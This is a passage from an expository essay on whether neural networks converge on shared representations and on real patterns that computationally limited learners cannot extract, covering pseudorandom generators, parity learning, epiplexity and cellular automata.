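The overlap between vision and language stayed stable when *k*, the number of neighbours compared, was always 1% of the collection. This is ten neighbours out of 1,024 but 150,000 out of 15 million, so it tests agreement on broad categories. The local agreement that Gröger and colleagues found is also at this coarse level.

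The scores may be low because captions leave out most of what is in a picture. Huh and colleagues found that longer captions improved agreement. Koepke and colleagues confirmed this with captions of up to 500 words, but the improvement levelled off at 100–250 words. Agreement reached 51–58% of the level between vision models on the full ordering of distances, and 83–92% on CKA, where broad differences count most.

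They also extended the original comparison to 55 language models. When they measured capability by reasoning and knowledge tests, the newer models' agreement with vision models levelled off instead of following the earlier trend. The trend partly continued when they used two measures closer to next-word prediction. Prediction seems to bring some agreement with vision models, but the gains on reasoning tests have not brought much more.

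### Translating between networks

If two networks' representations have the same structure, it should be possible to translate one into the other. Huh and colleagues cite experiments from 2015 in which researchers connected the early layers of one vision network to the later layers of another through a small trained layer. The combined network still performed well, although one network had been trained on objects and the other on scenes. In later work, a single linear layer connected a vision model to a language model well enough for the language model to caption images. These results show that the first network's representations contain information the second can use, but the connecting layer learns from matched examples, so it could do some of the reorganizing itself.

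Translating between networks without matched examples is a stricter test. Two unlabelled maps of the same 100 towns can be lined up by shape alone if the towns are irregularly spaced. In 2025, Jha and colleagues applied a similar idea to embeddings, the lists of numbers that networks give to texts. Their method relies on cycle consistency, which means that an embedding translated into the other network's space and back should return to where it started. This doesn't guarantee a correct translation, because a consistent mismatch would also return every embedding to its starting point. Koepke and colleagues add that the successes in matching vision and language come from restricted settings, such as collections of 100 object categories, and do not scale to realistic data.

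### The same outputs from different representations

Two networks can give exactly the same outputs even though an item's nearest neighbour differs between them. Suppose one network places three items at (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 2), and its last layer takes a weighted sum of the two coordinates. The first item's nearest neighbour is the second. Another network is identical except that the first coordinate is ten times as large and its weight is a tenth as large. Its outputs are the same, but the second item is now at (10, 0), so the first item's nearest neighbour is the third.

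Shi and colleagues studied what determines this choice in a linear autoencoder, a network that compresses its input and rebuilds it using only weighted sums. In an idealized form of training, the random starting weights determine how far each direction is stretched, and more data doesn't make separate runs agree, but adding weight decay, a penalty on large weights, does. Their experiments confirmed the main predictions in this simple model, but several predictions failed in ordinary networks that don't meet the model's assumptions.

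Stretching alone does not suggest that two networks have found different patterns, because a linear probe could recover the same information from both. Other differences are more fundamental. In 2025, Nielsen and colleagues showed that networks with nearly identical output distributions can have dissimilar representations. This might happen if the last layer gives a coordinate a weight of only 0.001, since the coordinate can then vary widely between networks and hardly affect their outputs. Kumar and colleagues found in the same year that networks with the same output can be organized very differently inside. Koepke and colleagues cite that work as evidence that compatible behaviour does not imply shared structure.

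These results weaken the argument from hard tasks, because even a perfect score leaves the representation partly undetermined. So when networks do form similar representations, the task can't be the whole explanation. Something in their design or training must also have contributed.

### Separating the world from other common causes

The networks in most of these comparisons are far from independent. Koepke and colleagues say they would expect networks trained on overlapping internet data to agree on broad categories. The 204 pairs combine 12 language models with 17 vision models. All 29 models are transformers, so the comparison varies the kind of data and the objective but not the basic design. Huh and colleagues acknowledge that researchers' preference for humanlike systems and the hardware they use may also make models more alike. They also expect larger models to reflect the biases of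 their data more accurately, which would make convergence on dataset patterns part of the hypothesis.

*The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) raises a further difficulty, which philosophers call the disjunction problem. Correlations alone can't determine what a feature represents. For example, part of a network might detect either aeroplanes or shiny tubes, and finding the same feature in a second network doesn't show which.

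A decisive comparison would vary the possible causes separately. Shi and colleagues list the conditions that can differ between two trained networks: the data distribution, the amount of data, the type of model, the objective and the training procedure. The list also has to include the target and how people collected the data.

| What the networks share | What differs | Likeliest cause if they agree |
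|---|---|---|
| Dataset and target | Design and training | A pattern in the data, from the target or from the collecting |
| Design and training | Dataset and target | The design |
| Target | Dataset, collecting method, design and training | The target |

For tumours, the last row would require hospitals with different equipment, staff and rules for choosing patients, and networks as different as a convolutional network and a transformer. The researchers would have to use the same test pictures for every network, choose the layers and the number of neighbours in advance, and compare networks that are about equally accurate. Training each design several times would show how much disagreement comes from random starting weights. Comparing autoencoder features would add another source of disagreement, because two autoencoders often split the same network's activity into different features.

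Nobody can do this with the largest language models, because their training texts overlap so much. Simulated data are more practical. Researchers could generate orbits under two force laws, record each set with two kinds of measurement error, and train several designs on every combination. If the similarity between networks depended on the force law and hardly at all on the measurement error or the design, the target would be the best explanation for that similarity. If the networks disagreed, the result would be harder to interpret, because both might have found real patterns, as the Keplerian and Newtonian networks did.

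## Real patterns that limited computation cannot extract

Networks can also agree because they all miss the same pattern. Some data have a very short description that no practical learning method is likely to find. Such data still contain a real pattern by Dennett's criterion, which requires only that a shorter description exist. But a network's limited computation affects which real patterns it learns.

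### Output that passes for noise

A pseudorandom generator stretches a short random string, called the seed, into a much longer one. For example, JAX, a software library for training networks, does this by encrypting the numbers 1, 2, 3 and so on with the seed as the key. A million bits made this way from a 256-bit seed have a short description, namely the program and the seed.

Cryptographers require that no efficient test can tell a generator's output from coin flips. Let *s* be a random seed of *k* bits and *u* a truly random string as long as the output of the generator *G*. Take any test *D* that runs in polynomial time, meaning that its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of *k*. The difference

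|Pr[*D*(*G*(*s*)) = 1] − Pr[*D*(*u*) = 1]|

must then be negligible, which means that as *k* grows it eventually falls below 1/*k*, 1/*k*², 1/*k*³ and every other fraction of this kind. Andrew Yao showed in 1982 that an equivalent condition applies to prediction. No efficient algorithm that has read part of the output can guess the next bit with more than a negligible advantage over chance.

With unlimited computation, one could run the generator on all 2²⁵⁶ seeds, discard those that don't match the output so far, and predict nearly every bit after the first few hundred. Generators that limited computation cannot predict exist only if one-way functions exist, which is unproven. The compressor that stores only a seed depends on the same assumption.

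Experiments test only particular algorithms, so they can't settle the matter either. *Securing Cryptography in the Age of Quantum Computing and AI* (2026) describes research that used neural networks to look for a statistical link between messages and their encrypted forms. The networks found nothing to exploit in properly set up AES, a standard modern cipher, but found leaks when it was set up badly.

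### Weaker generators that networks can learn

Many generators in everyday use don't meet the cryptographers' standard. A linear congruential generator multiplies the last number by *a*, adds *c*, and keeps the remainder after dividing by *m*, the modulus. With *a* = 5, *c* = 3 and *m* = 16, starting from 1, it gives

1, 8, 11, 10, 5, 12, 15, 14, 9, 0, 3, 2, 13, 4, 7, 6

and then repeats. The order looks irregular, but odd and even numbers alternate, and the remainders after dividing by 4 repeat every four numbers. *(How) Can Transformers Predict Pseudo-Random Numbers?* (2025) reports that transformers learn to use digit patterns of this kind. They could predict sequences with values of *a* and *c* that they had not trained on, for a fixed modulus as large as 2³².

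*Learning Pseudorandom Numbers with Transformers* (Tao and Barkeshli, 2025) examines a harder family, permuted congruential generators, which keep a hidden number and output only a scrambled part of it. One of them is the default generator in NumPy, a library for numerical computing. Transformers trained separately on each type of generator, with a modulus of 2¹⁶, predicted almost perfectly after reading 128 outputs of an unfamiliar sequence. When a simpler generator output only one bit of each hidden number, a transformer predicted that bit correctly 95% of the time by the 256th output.

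The transformers needed more outputs as the modulus grew. To reach 90% accuracy, they needed about ½√*m*, which is 128 for a modulus of 2¹⁶ and 1,024 for 2²², the largest that Tao and Barkeshli tried. NumPy's generator has a modulus of 2¹²⁸. If the trend continued that far, a transformer would have to read about 9 × 10¹⁸ outputs. By contrast, a method that cryptographers published in 2020 can recover the hidden number from 64 outputs, although it takes up to 20,000 hours of processor time and requires knowing the multiplier in advance. Existing algorithms can therefore extract the pattern in NumPy's numbers, but these networks probably cannot.

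Whether a network can extract a pattern also depends partly on what it has learned before. At a modulus of 2²⁰, a network that started from random parameters was only 4% accurate at the 640th output after 75,000 training steps. Networks that had first learned a smaller modulus learned the larger one without this long standstill.

### A simple rule that training misses

Suppose a lamp depends on 10 of 100 switches, and flipping any one of the ten switches the lamp between on and off. The lamp then shows the parity of the ten switches, meaning whether an odd or even number of them are up. Stating which ten matter takes only 44 bits. Someone who knows all ten can predict the lamp perfectly, but if the switches are set at random, someone who knows only nine does no better than chance.

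This is why gradual training has trouble with parity. Each adjustment is supposed to reduce the error a little, but a partly correct rule predicts no better than a wrong one. Algebra avoids this problem because each observation of the switches and the lamp gives one equation, and slightly more than 100 observations are usually enough to solve for the switches that matter.

According to *RL for Reasoning by Adaptively Revealing Rationales* (2025), researchers conjecture that the number of training steps certain standard networks need to learn the parity of *k* bits out of *d* grows at least as fast as *d*ᵏ⁻¹. They have proved this only under particular assumptions. Under the conjecture, learning the parity of 10 bits out of 100 would take roughly 10¹⁸ steps. If the training data include an intermediate result, so that the network has to combine two bits instead of three, the growth drops from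 *d*² to *d*.

Older proofs showed only that any given training method must fail on some parity, which left open whether it could learn a particular one. Shoshani and Shamir (2025), in *Hardness of Learning Fixed Parities with Neural Networks*, proved that a standard form of gradient training fails on every parity above a minimum size. Their proof covers ReLU networks with one hidden layer, so it doesn't apply to deeper networks.

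Networks can compute parity, but training may not find the parameters they need to do so. *A Sharper Picture of Generalization in Transformers* (2026) cites researchers who built transformers that compute parity and found that the loss rises and falls sharply around some of the key parameters. *Parity, Sensitivity, and Transformers* (2026) notes that some hand-built designs depend on choices that ordinary training can't make. *Transformers in Pseudo-Random Number Generation* (2025) proves that a transformer can simulate two common pseudo-random number generators, but the proof does not show that training would find the right parameters.

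Dead ends in training are not always to blame either. *Benign Loss Landscapes Can Coexist with Worst-Case Hardness* (2026) studies a different kind of model, a tensor network, with a small exact solution for the parity of all its inputs. Even from a half-learned solution, there is a route that lowers the error, but following it may still be very hard. A lack of memory is also an unlikely explanation. Ran Raz proved in 2018 that a learner needs either memory that grows with the square of the number of bits or exponentially many examples. For 100 switches, the algebraic method has to store about 10,000 bits, far less than a modern network holds.

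### Dividing data into structure and apparent randomness

Kolmogorov complexity gives the generator's output and the lamp's behaviour short descriptions, but it doesn't take into account how long a program runs. In *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, Marc Finzi and colleagues propose a measure that does. For a dataset *X*, they consider every program *P* that assigns probabilities to possible datasets within a time limit *T*, and choose the one that minimizes

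|*P*| + E[log₂(1/*P*(*X*))],

where |*P*| is the program's length in bits and E is the average over the datasets that the source might produce. This is the minimum description length principle with a time limit. The length of the chosen program is the epiplexity, the amount of structure that a learner with limited computation can extract. The second term is the time-bounded entropy, which measures how random the data still look. The table gives this entropy for three sources of a million bits, all of which have very low epiplexity.

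| Source | Entropy in bits, unlimited time | Entropy in bits, limited time |
|---|---|---|
| 0101… or 1010…, equally likely | 1 | 1 |
| Coin flips | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Pseudorandom generator with a random 256-bit seed | 256 | about 1,000,000 |

Nobody can search through every program, so Finzi and colleagues estimate epiplexity from the training of neural networks. The simpler of their two methods uses the regret, which is the area between the training loss curve and its final level. Suppose a network's loss averages 5 bits per token over the first 10 million tokens and 4 bits over the next 90 million, then stays at 3.5. The estimate is 1.5 × 10 million + 0.5 × 90 million, or 60 million bits. The area is small both for coin flips, where the loss never falls, and for a very simple pattern, where it falls almost at once.

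A badly tuned network would also learn slowly and leave a large area. To limit this problem, the researchers try many network sizes and training lengths and choose the combination with the shortest total description. Their more rigorous method measures how many bits it takes to guide a "student" network with data from a "teacher". Its estimates are typically several times smaller but usually rank datasets in a similar order, and the method is often two to ten times slower. *Compositional Objectives* (2026) points out that neither method gives a low-compute signal that engineers could use directly as a training objective.

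### What the measurements show

An elementary cellular automaton is a row of cells, each 0 or 1, in which a cell's next value depends only on its current value and those of its two neighbours. A table of eight bits specifies the whole rule. Finzi and colleagues gave transformers a row of 64 cells and trained them to predict the row 48 steps later.

| Rule | Loss during training | Epiplexity | Time-bounded entropy |
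|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | Falls quickly | Low | Low |
| 30 | Does not fall | Low | High |
| 54 | Falls slowly throughout | High | Medium |

Under rule 15, each cell takes the opposite of its left neighbour's value, so after 48 steps the row has moved 48 places to the right. Rule 30 scrambles the row so thoroughly that the networks learned nothing useful about it. Rule 54 produces moving shapes that a network can partly predict. The three rules are equally short, so a rule's length doesn't determine how much a network can learn from the data it produces.

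But the results for rules 30 and 54 reflect the limits of these transformers, not the time limit in the definition. Simulating 48 steps of 64 cells takes 3,072 updates, far less work than running the smallest network once. A short program could therefore predict the final row perfectly within the same time limit, so by the formal definition both measures would be low for all three rules. Finzi and colleagues list the use of a single type of network as a source of error and expect it to make little difference in most cases, but it makes a large difference here.

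The order of the data matters as well. The researchers trained networks on chess games with the final board placed either before or after the moves. It is easy to work out the board from the moves, but much harder to reconstruct the moves from the board. The networks that saw the board first had a higher loss but also a higher estimated epiplexity. After further training on judging who was winning, they did significantly better than the other networks, but the two groups did about equally well on chess puzzles. This fits the idea that the harder order taught the networks more about the board, though two tasks are not much evidence.

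For larger datasets, Finzi and colleagues use scaling laws, which are formulas fitted to the losses of many training runs. With unlimited computation and a dataset of *D* tokens, their estimate of epiplexity approaches

(*β*/(1 − *β*)) × *D*₀ᵝ × *D*¹⁻ᵝ,

where *D*₀ and *β* describe how the loss falls as the training data increase. With their figures for text, a trillion tokens contain about 90 billion bits of structure, or roughly 3% of the total description. A trillion tokens of 32 by 32 pixel images contain about 5 billion bits, or less than 0.2%. Most of the information in the images is the exact shade of each pixel, which networks can't predict.

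These amounts include patterns in the dataset, such as a phrase that thousands of websites copy from each other. *Thermodynamic Limits of Physical Intelligence* (2026) therefore distinguishes an agent's information about its environment from epiplexity in this sense. Measuring that information requires a benchmark that specifies the true state of the environment.

### How limits can favour higher-level patterns

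A learner with limited computation may need more structure than the process that produced the data did. In Sutskever's example of a detective novel, the author chooses the culprit and plants the clues, while the reader has to work out the culprit from those clues. Finzi and colleagues tested a simple version of this. A program drew up a random table of the chances that each of eight symbols follows another, then used it to generate a sequence of 512 symbols. They gave a network the sequence and only part of the table. The program had the whole table, but to reach the lowest possible loss, the network had to read the visible part and estimate the rest from the sequence. Its final loss indicates that it did both.

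Conway's Game of Life shows how limited computation can lead an observer to learn higher-level patterns. A table of 18 bits specifies the rule, since a cell is either alive or dead and has between zero and eight live neighbours. An observer with unlimited computation needs only this table and the current board to predict any future board. But on a board of 1,000 by 1,000 cells, 400 steps take 400 million updates. An observer without time for that can learn to recognize gliders, which move one cell diagonally every four steps, and redraw an isolated glider 100 cells along its diagonal. To handle a typical board, the observer also has to know other common shapes and what happens when they collide. These patterns take far more than 18 bits to describe, but they let the observer make useful predictions with much less computation.

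Finzi and colleagues have not proved that the Game of Life behaves this way under their formal definition, but they found evidence for a similar effect with rule 54. One group of networks predicted the row after 64 steps directly, and another wrote out every fourth row along the way. With little computation, the direct networks gave the shorter total description, and their epiplexity at first grew as computation increased. Above a certain amount of computation, the step-by-step networks suddenly did better, and both the total description and the epiplexity dropped sharply. These networks had probably learned the simple rule and were applying it repeatedly.

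This is good evidence that a shortage of computation can make a longer, more elaborate model worth learning. It is weaker evidence that the direct networks learned gliders, because the researchers inferred this from code lengths and did not look for gliders in the networks' activity. Locating a glider with a probe and then editing the activity to move it would be a better test, as probing and editing were for the discs in Othello. The researchers also expect cases like rule 54 to be uncommon. For natural data, they think more computation will usually reveal more structure, because simulating the world from the laws of physics would take far too long.

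Chaotic systems are another example. The Lorenz equations are a simplified model of moving air in which small errors grow quickly. With the scaling that Finzi and colleagues used, an error of one part in 1,000 becomes as large as the system itself after about seven units of time. They trained networks to predict the state after 30 units. Knowing the starting state made almost no difference to the loss, but the networks still learned the approximate shape of the butterfly-like region where the system spends its time. This shape is a pattern that remains useful after the system's exact state has become unpredictable.

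### Patterns that occur too rarely

A pattern that is easy to compute may still be hard to learn if it is rare. A pattern that occurs once in a billion tokens occurs 15,000 times in 15 trillion. If it saves ten bits each time, it saves 150,000 bits in total, so by the MDL principle a model should include it if stating it takes fewer bits than that. But like the exact counter for the a-b language, it hardly affects the average loss, lowering it by only 10⁻⁸ bits per token.

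The average somewhat exaggerates the problem, because training adjusts the network after each batch of data, not after the whole dataset. In a batch that contains the pattern, its ten bits count as much as any other ten bits. With batches of 4 million tokens, the pattern would appear about once every 250 batches. A network might well learn something simple from these examples, such as a fixed phrase, if the training in between didn't erase it.

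Rarity is a more serious obstacle when a pattern is also hard to learn. Suppose each of the ten bits is the state of a different lamp, and each lamp depends on three of the same 100 switches. Stating the rule for all ten lamps takes about 173 bits. If the conjecture about parity holds, and we ignore constant factors, training needs around 10,000 examples, so 15,000 might be enough. With four switches per lamp, the rule takes only 219 bits, but training would need around a million examples. The MDL principle would still clearly favour including the rule, and algebra could still find it from a little over 100 examples.

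### Whether structure relative to an observer is real

Dennett's remarks on observers seem to conflict. He holds that a pattern can exist even if nobody can find the shorter description, but he also writes that a pattern is "by definition" a candidate for recognition. The output of a good pseudorandom generator has a shorter description but does not seem to be a candidate for recognition.

Distinguishing between finding a description and using it reduces the conflict. Anyone who has the seed can regenerate the million bits almost instantly, so a short, fast description of that particular output exists. The time-bounded entropy is high only because it averages over all possible seeds, so no single program can have the right one built in. Dennett compares novices with expert chess players, who see patterns on a board that novices cannot. Someone with the seed has a similar but much greater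 advantage.

Dennett judged that frame F of the bar code contains no real pattern because the exceptions take up all the bits that the bars save. But he notes that his noise was pseudo-random. One frame has only 900 bits, so describing the noise generator could take more bits than it saved. If he had printed thousands of such frames from one seed, a program that drew the bars and then applied the noise would describe them in far fewer bits than a bit map. The bars would then be real by a standard that only requires a shorter description to exist. His verdict on frame F therefore holds only for a single frame or for an observer who can't work out the noise.

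Dennett's test for a real pattern doesn't require the shortest description, so a catalogue of gliders and other shapes in the Game of Life can pass if it covers enough boards. It still passes for an observer with time to run the game's rule, because more computation adds possible descriptions without removing any. A learner's limits therefore help determine which patterns are worth learning, but they don't make those patterns any less real.

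One could instead tie reality to usefulness, as Wallace does. The pattern in a generator's output might then be real only for someone who has the seed. This would fit how cryptographers treat such output, but it would also mean that publishing the seed makes a pattern real without changing the data. It seems simpler to say that the pattern was already there and the seed made it possible to extract. *Are We Ready for AI-Driven Discovery?* (2026) similarly distinguishes what is present in data from what a learner can extract, and adds that transforming the data can make hidden structure extractable.

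On this view, a network's failure to compress data is weak evidence that the data contain no pattern. A scientist relying on the transformers that made no progress on rule 30 would have had no reason to suspect that an eight-bit rule had produced every row.
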